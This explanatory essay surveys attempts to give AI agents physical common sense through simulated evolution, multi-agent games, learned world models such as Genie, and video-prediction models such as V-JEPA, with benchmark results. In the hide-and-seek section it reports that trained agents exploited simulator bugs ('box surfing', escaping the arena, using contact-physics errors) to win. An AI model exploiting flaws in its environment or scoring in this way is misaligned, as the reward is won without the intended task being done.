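Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, and his student Push Singh wanted to use simulated robots to study common sense. MIT Media Lab's *Robots with Common Sense* describes a simulated environment in which two robots would walk around, handle objects, build things together and talk about events in their world. The simulation was meant to test how a variety of hand-made ways of representing knowledge could work together, not to give the robots common sense through living there. A student project from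 2002, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Acquiring Common Sense Through Simulation*, came closer to the current idea by treating simulation as another way to acquire the knowledge.

Karl Sims, a computer artist, had already shown in 1994 that simulated evolution could produce surprising behaviour. His creatures were made of jointed blocks, and evolution shaped both the body and the network that moved it. Some swam or walked, and in one version pairs of creatures fought over a cube. The creatures evolved over generations but did not learn during their lives.

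### Clune's argument

Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, made the most ambitious version of the case in *AI-GAs* (2019). He contrasted two ways to build general AI. On the manual path, researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then combine them. He listed dozens of candidate components and noted that even the most ambitious attempts had combined only about six to thirteen. On the other path, researchers build an *AI-generating algorithm*, which starts simple and learns as much as possible, including the components.

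He gives two main reasons to expect this to work. The first is that learned solutions keep replacing hand-made ones in machine learning, much as Sutton argued in the same year. The second is that this approach has worked once, which is true of no other approach to general intelligence. Darwinian evolution is a very unintelligent algorithm, yet it went from simple replicators to the human mind.

Clune thinks an AI-generating algorithm needs three things:

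1. a way to search for network architectures, meaning how the parts of a network connect;
2. a way to learn the learning algorithm itself, which researchers call *meta-learning*;
3. a way to generate environments worth learning in.

Clune considers the third the hardest and least studied. An agent that has mastered a fixed world has nothing more to learn from it, so the worlds have to change as the agents improve. He and his colleagues had made a first attempt earlier in 2019 with POET, a program that develops obstacle courses and two-legged walkers together. It alters existing courses at random and keeps a new one only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also tries walkers from one course on the others. Skills developed on other courses let some walkers cross courses that the researchers could not train a walker to cross directly.

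Clune thought his path was somewhat more likely to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain. Progress since then doesn't clearly support either path. People designed the architecture of today's language models, but it is fairly simple, and the models learn most of the rest from text that people wrote.

### Bodies that make learning easier

One of the clearest experiments with both evolution and learning comes from Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*. Their simulated animals have a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs, which allows about 10¹⁸ different bodies. The procedure goes like this:

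1. The program creates 576 random bodies and gives each one a network with random settings.
2. Each animal practises for 5 million steps of reinforcement learning. Its average reward near the end of this "life" is its fitness.
3. The program picks four animals at random. The fittest of them becomes a parent, and its child gets a copy of its body with a mutation, such as an extra pair of limbs or a stiffer joint.
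4. The child starts with a new random network and has to learn everything for itself. When it joins the population, the oldest animal leaves.

A run covered about 4,000 bodies over ten generations and took less than 16 hours on 1,152 processors. Over those generations, the best animals' average time to reach a fixed standard fell by half. In one lineage, an eighth-generation animal matched its first-generation ancestor's final score in a fifth of the time.

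This is an example of the *Baldwin effect*, which James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896. Skills that ancestors learn late in life appear earlier in their descendants, even though parents don't pass on anything they have learned. In the genomic bottleneck experiments, by contrast, each generation's learning went straight back into the "genome". The result of Gupta and colleagues is more surprising because they did not select for fast learning; fitness depended only on the score at the end. They found that the evolved bodies were more stable and wasted less energy, and that bodies that used less energy tended to learn faster and finish with higher scores. If an animal's legs keep it upright, its network has less to learn about balance.

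Bodies that evolved in harder worlds were better at learning new tasks. Some animals evolved on flat ground, some on hills, steps and rubble, and some had to push a box to a target over that kind of terrain. The researchers then took the best bodies, gave them new random networks and trained them on eight unfamiliar tasks, such as getting up a slope or handling a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing world did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight, and the gap grew with a fifth of the training. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports a similar trend in a different kind of simulated robot. Over 30 generations, the robots gained steadily more from learning to walk as the population shifted towards large bodies with a few long limbs.

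Evolution in simulation can therefore find an inductive bias that helps with new tasks overnight. But this bias is in the body. An animal could inherit an expectation that hidden objects still exist only by inheriting something about its network, and Gupta and colleagues gave every newborn a random one. Evolving networks or learning rules that carry such expectations requires a larger search, and their experiment gives little idea of how much larger.

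### Competition as a curriculum

Competition can automate some of the work of designing harder and harder worlds, because each time one side improves, the other has a new problem to solve. Researchers call the resulting series of lessons an *autocurriculum*. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, describes hide-and-seek between two teams of one to three agents in a simulated arena with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The hiders get a head start while the seekers cannot move. After that, the hiders score +1 at each moment when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers score the reverse. Agents also lose points for straying too far, but they get no points for touching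 objects.

The agents went through six stages:

1. Seekers chase and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders build forts. They push boxes together or against walls and lock them.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers bring ramps and jump over the walls of the forts.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders use their head start to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.
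5. By 380 million games in total, the seekers take a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box and ride it to the fort.
6. The hiders lock every box before they build.

The researchers had expected the game to end at the fourth stage, and Quanta Magazine reports that they did not foresee the fifth, "box surfing". A flaw in the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground, so an agent on top of a box can hold on to it and move both itself and the box. Some hiders exploited other loopholes by running out of the arena behind a shield of boxes, and others used errors in the contact physics to get rid of the ramps. These agents had excellent physical common sense for their simulated world, but some of it would be wrong in ours.

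Competition was a good source of lessons. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents to seek out unfamiliar situations, a common way to get agents to explore without a task. These agents moved boxes a lot but built nothing recognisable when "unfamiliar" meant new positions for the boxes, and they moved the boxes much less when it covered everything an agent could perceive. The hide-and-seek agents did not need researchers to define what counted as unfamiliar, but fewer of the six stages appeared when the arena had less random variation.

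The weak point is transfer to new tasks. The team replaced the last layer of the trained agents' networks, which produces the outputs, and gave the agents five new tasks in the same kind of arena. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than untrained ones on three: two that tested memory and navigation, and one that involved putting boxes on marked spots. The fourth task resembled an infant experiment. The agent watches six boxes slide out of sight behind a wall, some to the left and some to the right, and its network has to output how many are on each side. Agents trained to seek novelty did slightly better on this than agents trained on hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek. In the fifth task, building a shelter around a cylinder, the hide-and-seek agents learned a little more slowly than untrained ones, even though they had built forts in their games.

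OpenAI concluded that the agents clearly could move objects precisely but could not use this skill in another context without a lot of retraining. Replacing the last layer may account for part of this. Even so, the results are much weaker than one would expect of common sense, which is useful mainly because it applies everywhere. The agents also had help from the start, because the simulator gave them the position, speed and size of each visible object as separate items. Like PLATO, they did not have to work out what the objects were.

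The agents needed a huge amount of practice. A person playing one game a minute without stopping would take more than 700 years to reach box surfing. On the computers, the fourth stage took 34 hours.

### Millions of different tasks

The agents may have transferred poorly because they had only ever played one game. DeepMind tested this with XLand, published in 2021, which generates games as well as arenas. Each goal in XLand combines simple relations between coloured objects, players and floors, such as "the purple pyramid is near the yellow sphere" or "you can see your opponent and your opponent cannot see you". Hide-and-seek is one of a vast number of games that XLand can generate. As an agent trained, the program kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

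Over five generations of training, the agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent in the last generation took 200 billion steps. DeepMind then tested them on generated tasks it had held back. They scored above zero, which is a low bar, on all but a handful of tasks that were impossible even for people. They had also learned a general strategy for when they didn't know how to reach a goal, which was to move objects around until something worked and then leave things as they were. On some complex new tasks, they did well after 30 minutes of extra training, while networks that started from scratch did not learn these tasks at all.

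AdA, which DeepMind published in 2023, used a later version of XLand in which the agent has to discover some rules by experiment. For example, two objects may turn into a third when they touch. The agent gets several attempts at each task. Its network's settings stay fixed during the test, so any improvement has to come from what it remembers of earlier attempts. On new tasks, AdA improved over a few minutes of play, about as fast as human players. It performed better with a larger network, a longer memory and a wider range of training tasks. AdA learned how to learn, which is Clune's second requirement, through ordinary reinforcement learning on enough different problems.

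XLand and AdA are better evidence for simulated childhoods than hide-and-seek is, because their agents transferred a way of approaching new problems. However, the new tasks all had the same basic physics, the same kinds of coloured shapes and the same way of stating goals as the old ones. Neither experiment showed that an agent could apply its knowledge in a kitchen, or even in an unrelated video game. XLand has no liquids, cloth, drawers or food, and someone would have to program each of them. So the worry about Cyc applies here too, except that people would be writing the everyday world into the simulator instead of into the agent.

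### Learning the simulator from video

The proposed way out is to learn the simulator too. A program can learn to predict video well enough for someone to move around inside its predictions. Such a program is a *world model*, and it produces an interactive scene roughly as follows:

1. It starts with a picture or a written description, and generates a first frame.
2. The user or agent does something, such as turning left.
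3. The model takes the frames so far and the action, and generates a likely next frame.
4. It adds this frame to the record and waits for the next action.

The model learns the probability of the next frame *x*ₜ₊₁ given all the earlier frames *x*₁ to *x*ₜ and the action *a*ₜ. Engineers train it on video, ideally with a record of the actions. Video games provide that record, but most video doesn't. The first of DeepMind's Genie models, in 2024, learned from internet videos of platform games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the system summarised the change between two frames with one of eight codes, and another part predicted the second frame from the first frame and the code. The codes came to work like buttons for moving left, jumping and so on.

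A physics engine keeps a list of objects and their positions, so a cup in a closed cupboard stays on the list. A world model of this kind has no such list. If you turn away from a tree and then back again, the tree is there only because the model has used the earlier frames to draw it again. The errors also add up. Suppose that at every frame there is one chance in a thousand that the model loses some particular detail. At 24 frames a second, the detail lasts a full minute with a probability of

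0.999¹⁴⁴⁰ ≈ 0.24,

and two minutes with a probability of about 0.06.

Genie 3, from August 2025, was the first in the series to run in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, say that it runs at 24 frames a second and that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory going back about one minute. TechSpot reported that Google later put the consistency at only around a minute, in a talk at a games conference. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also say that agents can do few things directly in a Genie 3 world, that a session lasts minutes, not hours, and that accurately modelling several independent agents in one world was still an open research problem. That last limit is serious for agents that are supposed to learn from one another, as in hide-and-seek.

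Its successor, Genie 4, came out as a research preview in October 2026. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announce in *Genie 4* that it adds sound, better physics and more natural human movement, and that Google's Gemini models help steer the scene. A scene now stays consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express's *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Details can still drift in longer sessions, and TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* mentions objects that abruptly change or vanish. Google opened the model to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*.

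### Agents inside learned worlds

DeepMind built these models partly as places to train agents. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025), Jack Parker-Holder told journalists that he hoped for a "Move 37 moment" for agents with bodies. The program AlphaGo played Move 37 in a 2016 game of Go. No expert would have considered the move, but AlphaGo had learned to favour it by playing against itself.

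DeepMind has tested its agent SIMA, which follows spoken or written instructions in 3D games, in worlds generated by Genie. SIMA sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it needs no special access to a game. In the first trials with Genie 3, the researchers gave SIMA a goal in a newly generated world. Genie 3 received SIMA's actions but not the goal, so it could not just generate a scene in which SIMA succeeded.

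SIMA 2, from November 2025, uses a Gemini model to reason about what to do. It learned first from recordings of people playing. It then practised by itself on tasks that another Gemini model set and scored, and improved at games for which it had no human recordings. DeepMind also put it into new Genie 3 worlds, where it could find its way around and follow instructions. DeepMind said SIMA 2 still had trouble with long tasks, remembered only a short stretch of what it had done, and was not very precise with the controls. The Free Press Journal reports in *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* that DeepMind also tried Genie 4 for rehearsing robot tasks in 2026.

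This comes closer to growing up in simulation than anything before it, because programmers no longer have to build the worlds. But each world lasts only two minutes at a time. An agent can learn in two minutes that balls roll downhill and that a screen can't pass through a box, since the events in the infant experiments take only seconds. It would need longer to learn its way around a town or find out what happens to milk left on the table.

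A deeper problem is that an agent can learn from a world model only what the model gets right. TechRadar points out that a model can show a ball rolling convincingly down a hill without having learned the rules behind the motion, and that it is most likely to go wrong when someone does something unusual. A young agent tries just such actions. For the agent to acquire common sense in a learned world, the simulator must already contain a good deal of it, drawn from recordings of the real world and of games that people made. The agent adds practice in using that knowledge. This could still be very valuable, since nobody learns to catch a ball by watching, but it makes the case for simulation depend more on recorded experience than the original version did.

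### What it would cost to rerun evolution

Clune's best argument was that evolution has already produced intelligence once. The usual reply is that no computer could repeat the process. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) try to estimate how much computation it would take. They count only the computation done by nervous systems and leave out the first few billion years of evolution, since engineers do not need to reinvent the cell.

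| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at any one time | 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons per insect, using the fruit fly's number | 10⁵ |
| Allowance for all other animals | × 10 |
| Years of evolution to simulate in one year of computing | 10⁹ |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | 1 to 10¹⁰ |

The first three factors give 10²⁵ neurons. This is a high estimate, because many insects have only a few thousand neurons each. The last factor varies so much because nobody knows how much detail matters. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and one with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Models that treat groups of neurons together could need as little as a thousandth of the computation of the simple model, and models that divide each neuron into many compartments could need up to ten thousand times as much as the realistic one.

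Shulman and Bostrom put the total at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second for a year. The upper figure is the product of their upper factors, but the lower factors multiply to 10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 1 = 10³⁴, and the paper does not explain the difference. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were then getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would have only just brought them to 10³¹, the bottom of the published range. Today, a million AI chips running at 10¹⁵ operations per second each would provide 10²¹, at lower precision, which is still too slow by a factor of at least 10¹⁰.

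The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anyone would need to simulate physics down to the smallest particles, which would be infeasible. An artificial world designed to reward the desired abilities would probably work better than a copy of nature, and a short test may measure an animal's abilities with a fraction of the computation needed to simulate its whole life. Using real robots instead of a simulation would be worse, since they can't run faster than real time and might take millions of years.

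### How much of evolution was waste

Engineers do not have to repeat everything evolution did, much of which had nothing to do with intelligence. A cleverer animal may lose out because its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature. Being able to learn helps little where most animals die young anyway. Much selection acts on the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and gets stuck on designs that a person would see how to improve. An engineer could avoid most of this by selecting directly for what matters and by setting tests that get gradually harder, as POET and XLand do.

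Nobody knows how much computation this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If a faithful rerun of evolution takes 10³⁴ operations per second, saving 5 orders still leaves 10²⁹, far beyond any computer, while saving 25 leaves 10⁹, which a phone can do. So a faithful rerun would take too much computation, but these estimates leave open whether a well-designed search would.

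The experiments so far are too small to narrow the range. Gupta and colleagues evolved useful bodies in 4,000 simulated lifetimes, very few compared with natural evolution, but they chose the limbs, joints, symmetry and learning algorithm themselves. Each such choice reduces the search but brings back some of the hand-designed knowledge that Clune hoped to do without.

### Was evolution lucky?

The simulation could also need far more computation than estimated, because the estimate assumes that simulating one planet is enough. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, anybody who wondered about the question would live on one of those planets and see that evolution had succeeded there. They would see the same thing if it succeeded nearly everywhere. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It weakens Clune's point that evolution is an existence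 proof, because our history proves only that intelligence can evolve, not that it is likely to evolve again.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In one thought experiment, a fair coin toss decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails). Each person wakes in a numbered room, and you find that you are in one of the first ten. On one view, you should reason as if you had been picked at random from everyone who exists. You would then be certain to find yourself in one of those rooms after heads but have only a 1% chance of it after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. On the other view, your existence already favours tails, because tails creates 100 times as many people. This cancels the evidence from your room number, so the odds are even. If we apply the second view to evolution, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, since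 that would produce far more observers like us. The first view does not support that conclusion, so we have to look at the history of life for clues.

The best clues come from animals that are not our ancestors, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not they had become clever. Octopuses can remember, signal to each other and use tools, though their last common ancestor with us was the worm that Moravec mentions. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. This evidence is more useful for common sense than for Shulman and Bostrom's question, because a good practical grasp of objects seems to have evolved several times, while no other living animal has reached human-level intelligence. That grasp could still have depended on some lucky feature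 of the shared ancestor, such as neurons, which evolved only once. Engineers can copy what they know about neurons, but that may not include everything that matters.

### Starting part of the way along

By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, our species accounts for very little of the computation. All the people alive before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them, less than a ten-millionth of the total. Simulating that population for ten million years, at the least demanding setting and in one year of computing, would take 10²⁵ operations per second instead of 10³⁴. That is a billion times fewer, though still too many for a million chips. An engineer who could start with something like an ape would therefore avoid almost all of the computation.

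Developers of simulated agents now take a shortcut of this kind. SIMA 2 started from Gemini, which had already learned from an enormous collection of text, images and video, whereas the hide-and-seek agents started from random settings. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has compared this sort of pretraining to a crude form of evolution. If the comparison holds, simulation only has to provide the childhood, and the cost objection is much weaker. But an agent like SIMA 2 then gets much of its common sense from records of the real world before it enters any simulator, so it is hard to tell how much the simulation adds.

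## The case for learning from the real world directly

Some researchers would skip the simulator and train agents in the real world, where the physics is always right and nobody has to build the environment. A simulator contains only what programmers wrote into it or what a network learned from recordings, and an agent trained in it also learns its errors. For example, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents became very good at surfing on boxes, which is impossible with real boxes.

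Researchers who hold this view disagree about how a machine should use the real world. Andrej Karpathy and Yann LeCun would start with recordings, Karpathy mostly with text and LeCun mostly with video. Rodney Brooks and Richard Sutton think a machine has to act in the world and learn from what happens.

### Text as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving cars. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the 2010s enthusiasm for training agents on games had been a misstep. His own project at OpenAI was an agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard, and he now thinks the project came far too early.

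The problem was that the agent started from nothing, which engineers call a cold start. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that sometimes earn a reward. Suppose a task takes ten clicks, with twenty places to click each time. Random clicking succeeds about once in 20¹⁰ attempts, or once in ten trillion, so the agent almost never gets a reward to learn from. Today's agents can use a computer because their developers start with a language model, which already contains a lot of information about web pages and how people use them.

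Animals avoid a cold start because of evolution. Karpathy's example is a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He says engineers will not rerun evolution, because nobody knows how, but they can train a network to predict the next word in internet documents. He calls this pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point from which reinforcement learning works. He compares the result to a ghost more than an animal, because it comes from imitating what people have written.

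Lenat started Cyc because nobody writes common sense down. Text can still supply it, since what people write is consistent with the facts they leave out. In millions of stories, someone who leaves a room stays out until they come back in, and a network predicts the next word better if it learns this.

Patel objected that evolution passes on little knowledge. The genome is too small to hold much, so it must carry something closer to a method of learning, whereas pretraining fills a network with facts. Karpathy replied that during pretraining a network absorbs facts but also develops general ways of solving problems, such as learning a new pattern from a few examples in a prompt. He suspects that the facts do some harm by making agents worse at anything unlike the internet, and he would like to remove many of them while keeping the problem-solving. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Andrej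 Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes an example from Karpathy's own work. Coding agents kept misunderstanding his unusual program, nanochat, by treating its code as though it followed the usual conventions.

Pretraining differs from evolution because a pretrained network has no genomic bottleneck. It has plenty of room, so it keeps many details that happen to be common on the internet.

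### LeCun's argument for video

LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks and was for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that text contains enough information about the physical world. He has supported this with a calculation. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million or so fibres of the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, the child has received

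16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 × 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes,

more than fifty times the 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text that he gave for a large language model. He later used one byte a second instead of ten, and compared the total with a larger collection of text, which made the two amounts about equal. Counting bytes is a poor way to compare them anyway, because most of what a child sees is almost the same as what it saw a moment earlier. The argument is stronger when it concerns content. People write about what they find worth mentioning, while a video of a kitchen shows hundreds of cups staying where somebody put them.

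In a video of a tree on a windy day, however, nobody could predict where every leaf will be in the next second. A network trained to predict the video pixel by pixel will use much of its capacity on the leaves, and it often produces a blur, which is the average of all the positions they might take. LeCun therefore proposed that the network should predict an abstract summary of what comes next, which can include the tree and leave out the exact position of each leaf.

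### How V-JEPA works

Meta's V-JEPA applies this proposal to video. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, whose authors include LeCun, describe the training:

1. The program takes a short clip and hides part of it, usually a large block in the same place in every frame.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible part into a set of numbers, its *representation*.
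3. A second copy of the encoder produces a representation of the hidden part.
4. Another network, the predictor, tries to work out the hidden part's representation from the visible part's.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the error smaller.

If *x* is the visible part and *y* the hidden part, the error is

‖*p*(*f*(*x*)) − *f*′(*y*)‖₁,

where *f* is the encoder, *f*′ its second copy and *p* the predictor. The bars mean that one adds up the sizes of all the differences between the two sets of numbers.

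The encoder could easily get this error down to zero without learning anything by giving every video the same representation. The second copy helps to prevent this. The training algorithm does not adjust it directly, and its settings drift slowly towards those of the main encoder, so the predictor has a fairly stable target. Nobody labels the videos or marks where the objects are.

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA by using its prediction error as a measure of surprise. They gave the encoder the first frames of a video, used the predictor to predict the representation of the next frames, and compared the prediction with the representation of the actual frames. As with PLATO, V-JEPA gets a pair of videos right if its error is larger for the impossible one. It had no training on the task or the test videos.

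### What V-JEPA learned from video

The main version of V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys test, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests, GRASP and InfLevel. On all three tests, a network that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks.

For a more detailed comparison, the researchers trained a smaller version on online instructional videos. The table gives its average scores where it clearly beat untrained networks.

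| Test | What the impossible videos violate | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Objects do not go out of existence | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Objects move along unbroken paths | 86% | 51% |
| IntPhys | Objects keep their shape | 84% | 52% |
| GRASP | Unsupported objects fall | 98% | 58% |
| GRASP | Objects fall as gravity requires | 75% | 55% |
| GRASP | Objects move as inertia requires | 62% | 54% |
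| InfLevel | Objects do not go out of existence | 72% | 53% |

The model showed no reliable gain on collisions, on objects changing colour, or on the rule that solid things do not pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions are rarer in the training videos, or that a machine may need to handle objects to learn about them. The reported scores are also slightly generous because they use the length of video context that worked best for each model and property.

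V-JEPA still scored above 70% on every IntPhys property when trained on only 128 hours of unique video. The total amount of training stayed the same, at the equivalent of 30 years of viewing, so the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times. The choice of videos mattered more than the quantity. A version trained only on short clips of people doing things like throwing or uncovering an object scored near chance.

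Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can acquire intuitive physics without built-in core knowledge. Their evidence is good for the persistence of objects, which V-JEPA learned from ordinary video. DeepMind's networks learned it only when the objects were already marked out, as in PLATO. The evidence is weaker for solidity, which PLATO learned but V-JEPA showed no clear sign of learning.

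### A harder test

The 98% result did not carry over to a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which Meta released a few months later. The test has 1,416 realistic videos made with a game engine, each about ten seconds long and many with a moving camera. In every video, something hides the important object for a while, often for longer than in earlier tests.

The videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in it, and either continues straight or changes direction. Two of the videos show possible events, with the ball continuing straight when there is no brick and changing direction when there is one. The other two show impossible events. A system that finds one kind of movement more predictable, whether or not there is a brick, will get half of the set wrong.

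| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2, a larger successor | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 56% |
| People | not given | 96% |

The gap is probably larger than these figures suggest. Bordes and colleagues tried most systems with about a dozen different settings and reported the best result. Systems that predict video also had the easier job of comparing two videos, while people rated one video at a time. However, the human figure benefits from a majority vote among three raters.

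Memory is a likely reason for the collapse. Most of these systems can process only a few dozen frames at once. If the frames are close together, the object may have disappeared before the first of them, and if they are far apart, the movement becomes jerky and hard to predict. So IntPhys 2 partly tests how long a system can keep track of something, which today's video models do poorly. The result therefore does not prove that they learned no physics, but common sense also depends on remembering objects for more than four seconds.

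Newer results from video models are only a little better. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports scores of roughly 55% to 68% on IntPhys 2 for small classifiers trained to tell possible from impossible videos using the internal representations of several encoders and video generators. Training on video closer to what children see does not seem to be enough. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on video from children's head cameras, and it stayed at chance. The language models that Bordes and colleagues tested are now several generations old, so their scores don't indicate what current ones can do.

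### Does the error measure surprise?

A network can also have a large prediction error for reasons unrelated to physics, such as an unusual colour or a complicated movement. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this on V-JEPA 2 in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*. In their experiment, a ball drops towards either the solid part of a platform or a gap in it, then either stops at the height of the platform or keeps falling. Stopping is normal above the solid part but impossible above the gap.

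Across 256 versions of the scene, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything for it to land on, so it gave the right answer over the gap and the wrong one on the platform. A single error threshold for calling a video impossible classified 81% of the gap videos correctly but only 27% of the platform videos, and it wrongly flagged 69% of all the possible videos as impossible. In a separate test with a smaller V-JEPA 2, freezing a video on a single frame usually raised the error, even though nothing impossible happens in a still picture.

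This preprint's three authors list Bulgarian secondary schools as their affiliations, and other groups have yet to confirm the result. But the experiment is easy to repeat, and it raises the same doubt about V-JEPA 2 that critics raised about the infants in the drawbridge experiment. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) proposes also checking whether the error rises at the place and moment of the impossible event. If V-JEPA's error rises somewhere else, a correct answer on a pair of videos means much less.

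These findings are evidence against treating the error as a direct measure of surprise. The network may still have learned some physics, since Hristov and colleagues also trained a classifier on V-JEPA 2's representations that scored 58% on IntPhys 2, slightly better than chance.

### Do video generators learn physical laws?

A video generator has to draw every frame in full, so its physical mistakes are visible to anyone. Some researchers argue that a network cannot predict how a video continues unless it has learned that things fall and that juice colours water. Sceptics answer that the network may only be reproducing common patterns from its training data.

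In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues at ByteDance tested whether video generators learn physical laws, using videos of balls that move according to simple ones. A ball with no forces on it, for instance, keeps a constant velocity *v*, so its position is *x*₀ + *vt*. Generators trained on a certain range of speeds made very accurate predictions for other balls in that range. Their errors were far larger outside it, and neither a bigger network nor more videos from the same range fixed this. When the researchers left medium speeds out of the training videos, a generator tended to make a medium-speed ball move at one of the speeds it had trained on. They concluded that the generators were imitating the most similar training examples and had not learned the law. Training on more varied combinations of objects, however, greatly reduced errors on new combinations. This is encouraging for networks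 trained on very large collections of real video, which have fewer gaps.

The best-known test with real events is Physics-IQ. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (January 2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck standing in the middle. A video model receives either the first three seconds of a clip or only the last frame of that opening, and has to generate the next five seconds.

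The score depends mainly on whether things move in the right places at the right times. If the moving areas in the real and generated videos each cover 100 pixels and share 50, the overlap is 50 out of a combined 150, or one third. The researchers filmed every experiment twice and set the scale so that a second real take scores 100%. The best generator scored 29.5%, and how realistic a generator's videos looked was unrelated to its score.

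Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test in *Physics-IQ Verified* and judged that 69 of the test's 198 written descriptions were unclear and that 59 of its videos contained irrelevant movement. One description had a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but didn't give its speed, and a generator produced a ball that stopped. OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 but only 12.7 in April 2026 with the same descriptions. Better descriptions doubled the later score, largely because Sora 2 moved the camera less. None of this has much to do with whether a generator has learned physics. On the corrected test, the best of six generators scored about 35 out of 100.

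Physics-IQ also treats one real recording as the only right answer, although a splash can land in more than one place. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) instead measures whether a generated video meets physical criteria set in advance. Its 40 tasks cover fluids, light, heat and magnetism as well as mechanics. Of eight generators, the best scored 57.76 out of 100, and scores varied a lot from task to task.

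As of late 2026, video generators still often get physics wrong, though how much they get wrong depends on the test. This is also a problem for training agents in learned simulators, because a world model such as Genie is itself a video generator.

### Why watching may not be enough

A network that learns only from observation has trouble telling what causes what. People carry umbrellas on rainy days, so a network can use umbrellas to predict rain without learning which causes the other. Opening an umbrella on a dry day immediately shows that umbrellas don't cause rain. Motamed and colleagues mention this difficulty as one of the main arguments against learning physics by observation, and point out that children constantly run such experiments with their toys.

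In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment on whether an animal has to move in order to learn to see. They kept kittens in the dark for their first weeks, then put them in pairs into a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, which was connected by bars to a small basket that carried the other kitten through the same movements. Both kittens therefore saw much the same thing, but only the one that walked controlled what it saw.

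The kittens that had walked learned to put out their paws as a surface approached, blink at an oncoming object, and avoid the deep side of a glass floor over a drop. The kittens that had been carried did none of this reliably, but they could do it after two days of walking freely in a lit room.

The usual interpretation is that a kitten has to connect its own movements with the changes they cause in what it sees. But the passengers may have stopped paying attention to the view because their leg movements had no effect on it. Richard Walk and his colleagues later studied kittens that sat still and watched interesting moving things, and argued that attention could take the place of movement. The passengers' quick recovery also suggests that they lacked only the connection between seeing and moving.

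If so, a machine might get most of its knowledge from watching and add the connection later. Meta tried this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. After training on more than a million hours of internet video, the program trained on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, together with the arm's commands, and learned to predict what each command would do. To move an object, it predicted the results of many possible commands and chose the one whose result best matched a picture of the goal. In laboratories absent from its training data, it picked up and moved new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts.

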